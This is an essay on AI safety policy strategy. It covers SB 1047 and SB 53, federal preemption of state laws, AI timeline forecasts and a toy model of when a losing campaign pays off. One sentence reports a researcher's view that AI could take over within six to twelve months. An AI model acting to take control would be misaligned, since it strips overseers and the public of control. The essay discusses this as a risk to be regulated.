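Public First's funding is less secure than it looks because half of its donations came from Anthropic. If the company turned against a bill, the network could lose its largest donor when it most needed money. Other funding exists. UA.News reports that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, spent over $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, and plans to oppose others with AI industry backing. The evidence on staff is mostly individual cases, such as Nathan Calvin's move from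 one sponsor of SB 1047 to another.

Legislative defeats usually come with stated reasons, but the ones Newsom wrote for his veto were only partly reliable. Lessons about procedure are easier to draw. The 269-page draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. They split it into parts, and the parts assigned to the science committee cleared that committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

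Opponents can also learn from failed campaigns. After the ten-year ban on state AI laws failed, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said state rules "can't simply be replaced with nothing", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). The next serious proposal for preemption included audits and penalties.

### Where a second attempt could happen

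A bill that fails in one state can reappear in another the next year. In November Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

Congress could still block state AI safety laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office. The accompanying freeze on state rules about how companies build models would last three years unless Congress renewed it. If the act passed in 2027, states could not adopt such rules until 2030. Trahan's revised version would leave stricter state laws in place.

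The executive branch has been slower. The Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws in January 2026, but several other steps in the president's order had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Delay helps the states, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said of preemption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because state laws keep accumulating and differ from one another (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

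### What opponents have left to gain

Leading the Future already has staff, donors and $125 million, and it intends to spend again in 2028. Another defeated safety bill will therefore strengthen the opposition less than SB 1047 may have, much as California's smoking measures did little to strengthen a tobacco industry that was already on alert.

The harm could instead come from scaring legislators. Leading the Future put $27.4 million into primaries, partly to shape candidates' positions on AI, and a legislator who saw how much it spent against Bores may decline to sponsor the next bill. But Rutinel and Wiener wrote strong AI laws and won. Whether new sponsors come forward in 2027 will be better evidence of this harm than either side's spending.

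### How much time is left

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has moved its forecast dates several times this year. In April its best-known member, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave mid-2028 as his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. His colleague Eli Lifland said mid-2030. Both dates, from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), were more than a year earlier than their forecasts three months before.

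In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI.

They changed their forecast mainly because of a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI now causes about 80 percent of the speed-up. The public version of its study omits the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.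 Because the forecast moved so far on one study, another study could move it back.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, before METR's study. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Automating AI research is a narrower achievement, so the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. But a company with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would probably not need another 23 years to reach AGI.

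Recent forecasting errors are a reason to put less weight on the later date, 2050, though being wrong about 18 months does not prove that someone is wrong about 25 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months and found that experts had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had done worse. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

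Earlier campaigns show how much time a recovery can take. Suppose an AI safety bill fails in September 2027:

| Earlier case | Gap between loss and win | Same gap after September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California AI bill | 1 year | 2028 |
| Same-sex marriage in Maine | 3 years | 2030 |
| California smoking measures, Proposition 10 to Proposition 99 | 8 years | 2035 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive before even the fastest of these recoveries could be completed. The slowest would be complete fifteen years before the expert panel's median date. All three campaigns eventually won, so a new campaign should probably expect a longer gap between losing and winning. In the cannabis count, which included the failures, few losses led to a win within four years.

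A law passed after the 2027 milestone could still govern how companies use the systems they have built, but it would be less useful if the most dangerous decisions had already been made or the companies had become too powerful to regulate. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody slows down. If companies do, whether by choice or because a law requires it, advocates will have more time for a second attempt.

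### The model with a short and a long timeline

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model's inputs interact. The chance that a second attempt comes in time, s, is 0.25 on a short timeline and 0.9 on a long one. Suppose a strong safety law is worth 100 and a campaign for it costs 3. If the campaign loses, it raises the chance of a later win by 12 percentage points through new capacity and lowers it by 4 through counter-mobilization and lost credibility. The group could instead spend the same money on research and training, which would provoke no opposition and raise the later chance by 15 points.

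| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that has lost | −1.0 | +4.2 |
| Campaign with a 5% chance of winning | +3.9 | +8.8 |
| Research and training only | +0.8 | +10.5 |

The loss has zero net value at s = 0.375, so a modest change in the timeline can make it worthwhile or harmful. Other inputs can also change the result. On the long timeline, the loss becomes harmful if the damage rises from 4 points to 9. On the short timeline, it becomes worthwhile if the campaign costs 1 instead of 3, which might happen if the group only had to reintroduce an existing bill.

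Many advocates would say that preventing a catastrophe is worth far more than 100. If it is worth 1,000, the loss on the short timeline is worth +17. The cost of the campaign then hardly matters, and whether the result is positive or negative depends almost entirely on whether the campaign builds more capacity than it destroys. But a higher value also makes research and training worth more, so it does not help advocates choose between those and a campaign.

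With these numbers, a campaign is better than research and training if its chance of winning exceeds about 2 percent on the short timeline, or 7 percent on the long one. A group that considers the two timelines equally likely can use the average value of s, which puts the threshold at about 4 percent.

A short timeline is a reason to campaign now, but it weakens the case for valuing a loss. Work that prepares a group for a later attempt, including training and research, becomes less valuable, and the chance of winning this time becomes the main consideration. An advocate who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is inconsistent if she defends a hopeless bill because it will build the movement, since she doesn't expect the movement to have time to benefit.

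### Ambitious demands, modest bills or research first

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious AI bill in Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of the gamble on superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

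The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI labs to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that he offers the plan as a proposal, not a prediction.

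Advocates of such demands argue that a law requiring companies to publish safety plans will not stop them from building uncontrollable AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

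Critics can reply that the ban cannot pass soon. President Trump could veto it, and he has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". The next president takes office in January 2029, which is too late on the timeline that makes a ban seem most urgent. Advocates can answer that alarming events change what is possible, as the incidents of summer 2026 did for voluntary pauses. Their case then depends more on the chance of another such event, and on having a bill ready for it, than on what they would learn from a defeat.

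Lawmakers who favor narrower bills point to existing agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and outside audits, so Congress could act on those quickly. Lieu has worked on a bill that combines bipartisan proposals. In September, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were drafting a bill on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, and Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text.

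A modest law is a win, so its supporters have less need of the argument for losing forward. The best objection to such a law is that it may make a stronger one harder to pass. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law can say they have dealt with the problem, and a federal law may come with a freeze on stronger state rules. But a bill that can attract both parties need not be weak. SB 53 has no provision for suspending AI development, but the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

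The argument for putting research and expertise first is close to Leicht's, and METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence for it. Within a week, that one report by outside evaluators had changed the published forecasts of people who had studied the subject for years, and few lost campaigns could match that. The ambitious side also has unfinished research. The day after Plan A came out, its co-author Thomas Larsen wrote that there was still "lots of work left to do", according to the AI Futures Project.

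But METR could only study what Anthropic let it see, and better evidence does not oblige anyone to act on it. thezvi complains that people who changed their minds because of the report should have believed what the companies were already saying. Like a lost campaign, research also depends on a later campaign to produce a law, and on the short timeline that campaign may come too late.

thezvi himself puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it fails without a fallback when things take longer. For a group that agrees, the best choice may be a bill with a real chance of passing now whose text, sponsors and staff would still be useful in 2029.

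### Which campaigns can afford to lose

A campaign for a state bill is the easiest kind to retry after a loss. The sponsor can reintroduce the text, legislators' votes show whom to persuade, and advocates know from the legislative calendar when they can try again. SB 1047 had all these advantages, which helps explain why its supporters got a weaker law only a year later.

Lawsuits are riskier. The president's order told officials to look for state AI laws that burden interstate commerce, raise constitutional concerns or make AI systems distort "truthful outputs". If a federal appeals court struck down one state's safety law on one of those grounds, opponents could use the ruling against similar laws elsewhere. Colorado avoided that risk only by weakening its law first. Safety advocates cannot always choose when to go to court, because the government or a company may sue first, but they can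 draft laws narrowly enough to survive a challenge.

A public demand that nobody has the power to grant takes little effort to make, but its organizers learn little when it fails. The labs that ignored the 2023 pause letter did not have to vote or give their reasons, so its organizers could not tell how close they had come. Sanders and Casar have put a similar demand into a bill. Their bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but supporters can reintroduce it, ask for a hearing and count the cosponsors. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to make a pause and a ban a priority from their first day in the majority.

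Campaigns for a treaty or a single national law get the fewest second chances. Plan A needs the United States and China to agree to slow down, and a failed negotiation could leave each side less willing to trust the other. Climate activists had six years between the Copenhagen and Paris summits. Safety advocates may lose more if Congress passes a weak law that overrides state laws than if it does nothing. On the short timeline, even a three-year freeze on state laws might last for the whole period that matters.

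### Measures to fix before a campaign

The AI Futures Project's experience shows why a group should choose its measures in advance. In 2025 its forecasters predicted how prominent AI would become in a public survey. By August 2026 the survey showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent to the forecasters. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) objected that the forecasters mostly heard from people who already cared about AI. One forecaster agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the chosen measure over the group's impressions. Campaigners are at least as likely as these forecasters to make a mistake when they judge their own defeat.

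A state campaign with eight paid staff might write down something like this before it starts:

| Measure, one year after a loss | Expected | Counts against the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still working on AI policy, in any organization | 6 of 8 | Fewer than 4 |
| Annual budget | At least 80% of its earlier level | Less than half |
| Legislators who sponsor a similar bill for the first time | 2 | None |
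| Main provisions of the lost bill that appear in a new one | At least half | Fewer than a quarter |
| New money opposing the next bill | Less than the advocates add | More than twice what they add |

The group should also write down the date of its next chance and its own forecast of the date after which a chance would come too late. A national campaign could also count the members of Congress who speak publicly about catastrophic AI risks, another possible measure the same forecaster mentioned.

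Most of SB 1047's sponsoring organizations returned for SB 53, but most of its named allies did not, and SB 53 kept only some of the earlier bill's main provisions.

A group using these measures could still credit the campaign with changes that would have happened anyway. To check for this, the group could choose several similar states where nobody is planning a bill before the campaign starts, and track them too. If after two years those states have passed equally strong laws, or have as many legislators willing to sponsor one, the group should conclude that the lost campaign added little, even if every volunteer came back. The exception is if those states borrowed the bill's text or relied on the campaign's former staff.
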